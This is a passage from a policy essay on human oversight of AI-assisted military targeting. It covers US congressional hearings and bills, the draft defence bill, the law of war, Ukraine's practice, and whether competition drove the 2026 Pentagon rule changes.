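Airports have a partial remedy for inattention. Their security software occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag, to keep screeners alert and check who is paying attention. An army could similarly add known false targets to an officer's queue, provided the system removed each one before any weapon could fire.

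To investigate a strike, an army also has to know what part the software played in it. When asked about reported AI-assisted strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had played a role, according to a commentary in Tech Policy Press. An army that can't tell whether software recommended a target is unlikely to know how long anyone spent checking the recommendation.

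### What Congress has heard and proposed

Witnesses before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission raised the same worry on 16 September 2026, warning that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The commission is a bipartisan House body that holds hearings but cannot write laws.

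The notice for the hearing, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses: Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA; Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch; Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance; Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a critic of the Iran campaign; and Joe Chapa, who studies applied ethics at the University of Massachusetts Boston. No serving commander was listed to explain the disadvantages of a slower review, so the hearing is better evidence of what critics fear than of how officers work.

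Senators had introduced several bills on military AI by then. The table draws on Just Security's comparison of them.

| Sponsors | What the bill would do for human judgment |
|---|---|
| Coons and Reed | Sort AI systems by how much human judgment they need |
| Schiff | Let operators shut systems down, and make them assess whether recommendations are lawful |
| Slotkin | Require proof that AI used in applying force errs no more often than trained people |
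| Gillibrand | Send uncertain or unusual results to a person for further review |
| Kelly | Design systems and training so that operators understand what a weapon is doing |
| Kelly and Cotton | Make the Pentagon study how AI affects soldiers' skills |

Just Security observes that these bills don't specify how much time and information an operator needs. Schiff's bill comes closest to requiring deliberation, because nobody can assess the legality of an attack in half a second. Slotkin's test, by contrast, would give a government an argument for removing human operators if software became more accurate than people, though her bill also prohibits some uses outright.

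The Senate Armed Services Committee adopted much of the Coons–Reed and Kelly texts in its draft defence bill. Kelly wanted people to keep authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). The draft would turn the directive's review process into law, set up a record of failures and near misses, and prohibit AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. It would also allow the command for autonomous warfare, according to the committee's summary.

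The House Armed Services Committee's version of the defence bill gives the Pentagon more discretion. The committee's published list of sections puts an update of the policy on autonomous systems directly after a framework for rapidly deploying AI models. In early December Congress was still working on the bill, and no statute yet limited how far the Pentagon could automate a decision to fire.

### What keeps a rule in place

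Putting the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into a statute would matter more now than it would have in 2025, because the Barrier Removal Board may waive only requirements that are not in statutes. Congress could protect the requirement from waivers by enacting the same wording, but officers could still interpret it as loosely as they do now.

The law of war is harder to escape, since neither the Pentagon nor Congress can release an officer from it. A commander who orders an unlawful strike remains responsible whatever the software recommended. But courts and investigators usually examine a strike long afterwards, if at all, and they have to show that the commander should have known better, which is difficult when the commander relied on software that was right 990 times out of 1,000.

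Commanders also have a practical reason to want weapons they can control. Horowitz told NOTUS he was not very worried about changes to the directive, because he trusts the military to put reliability first when it chooses weapons. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned the 1991 Gulf War air campaign, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it.

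Commanders do want control, but this protects deliberation only in part. They want to be sure that a weapon attacks what it should and stops on command. With a sufficiently reliable weapon, they can have both and still approve 200 targets at a time. Horowitz seems to recognise this, since he also told NOTUS that Congress should write into law that people make the decision to use force.

Accidents can change practice faster than any legislature, as the loss of the F-18 did for Patriot. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, tried to use the prospect of accidents in a letter to Hegseth (Gallego, 2026). He asked what would protect American troops if a hurried update of the directive cut testing short or limited commanders' judgment, and how the new version would prevent friendly fire. Soldiers shot by their own side's drones would probably move Congress more than foreign civilians killed in a strike.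 The strike on the school at Minab is evidence for this, because as far as is known, the Pentagon has not tightened its rules for approving targets since.

Allies have leverage that American voters lack, because US aircraft and drones often need an ally's permission to use its bases or cross its airspace. Gallego also asked whether enemies might deliberately cause an incident with an autonomous weapon to make allies withdraw that permission, according to the Office of Senator Gallego. An ally could instead set conditions in advance, such as requiring that a person approve any attack launched from its territory. A government outside the US chain of command would then help enforce the deliberation requirement. This works only while the US needs the base more than it wants to skip the approval, and an ally that depends on American protection may not dare to insist.

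### What Ukraine still leaves to people

Ukraine has more reason than the US to drop human approval, since it is fighting for its survival against an enemy who jams its drones. Even so, its forces have mostly left people to choose the target and decide to attack. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with drones smuggled into Russia in lorries. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the operation used 117 drones and a corresponding number of operators, and took about a year and a half to prepare. Parked bombers allow plenty of time for deliberation, and Ukraine lost nothing important by deliberating.

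Ukraine's practice of keeping a person in charge is weaker evidence of restraint than it looks, because it is also the best way to hit moving vehicles as long as AI targeting copes badly with them. The real test will come when software chooses targets as well as a skilled pilot and jamming continues. But Ukraine does show that an army can spend years under extreme pressure without handing the whole kill chain to software.

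### Whether competition caused the American changes

If faster opponents were forcing the US to loosen its rules, we would expect the changes to follow an opponent's actions and to concentrate on engagements where seconds matter. The counter-drone guidance fits this fairly well, since defenders often have only seconds. Even there, Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that a spokesperson contrasted a "fast-moving threat" with a "slow-moving bureaucracy", which is a complaint about purchasing, not about the person who approves the shot.

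The January strategy is hard to explain as a response to faster opponents. Hegseth issued it before the war with Iran, and he pointed to no battle the US had lost by being too slow and no opponent that had removed human approval. He wrote that the US must build on its lead. In the spring he told senators "We absolutely have to stay ahead", according to Good Morning America (2026). A state that is ahead may reasonably fear losing its lead, but it has more time to choose how to respond than one that has fallen behind. In the strategy, Hegseth also covers office software and attacks "Utopian idealism" and diversity programmes, which are unrelated to the speed of an enemy's weapons.

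Trump's memorandum of June 2026 comes closer to the critics' argument, because it accuses competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". It gives no example, though the government may have secret evidence. It also blames previous administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and dependence on single suppliers, complaints that would exist without any competitor.

Competition did influence the 2023 version of the directive. The former official in War on the Rocks cites jamming in Ukraine as one reason for the update, since it showed why drones sometimes need to work without their operators. But the Pentagon responded by clarifying its rule and adding to the review, though it also widened the exemption for some defensive weapons.

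On the public record, officials seem to have wanted most of the 2026 changes anyway and to have justified them by pointing to competitors. This puts a deliberation requirement at risk, because officials can cite a race whether or not an opponent is winning it. But a later government, or Congress, could also reverse the changes without waiting for Russia or China to slow down.
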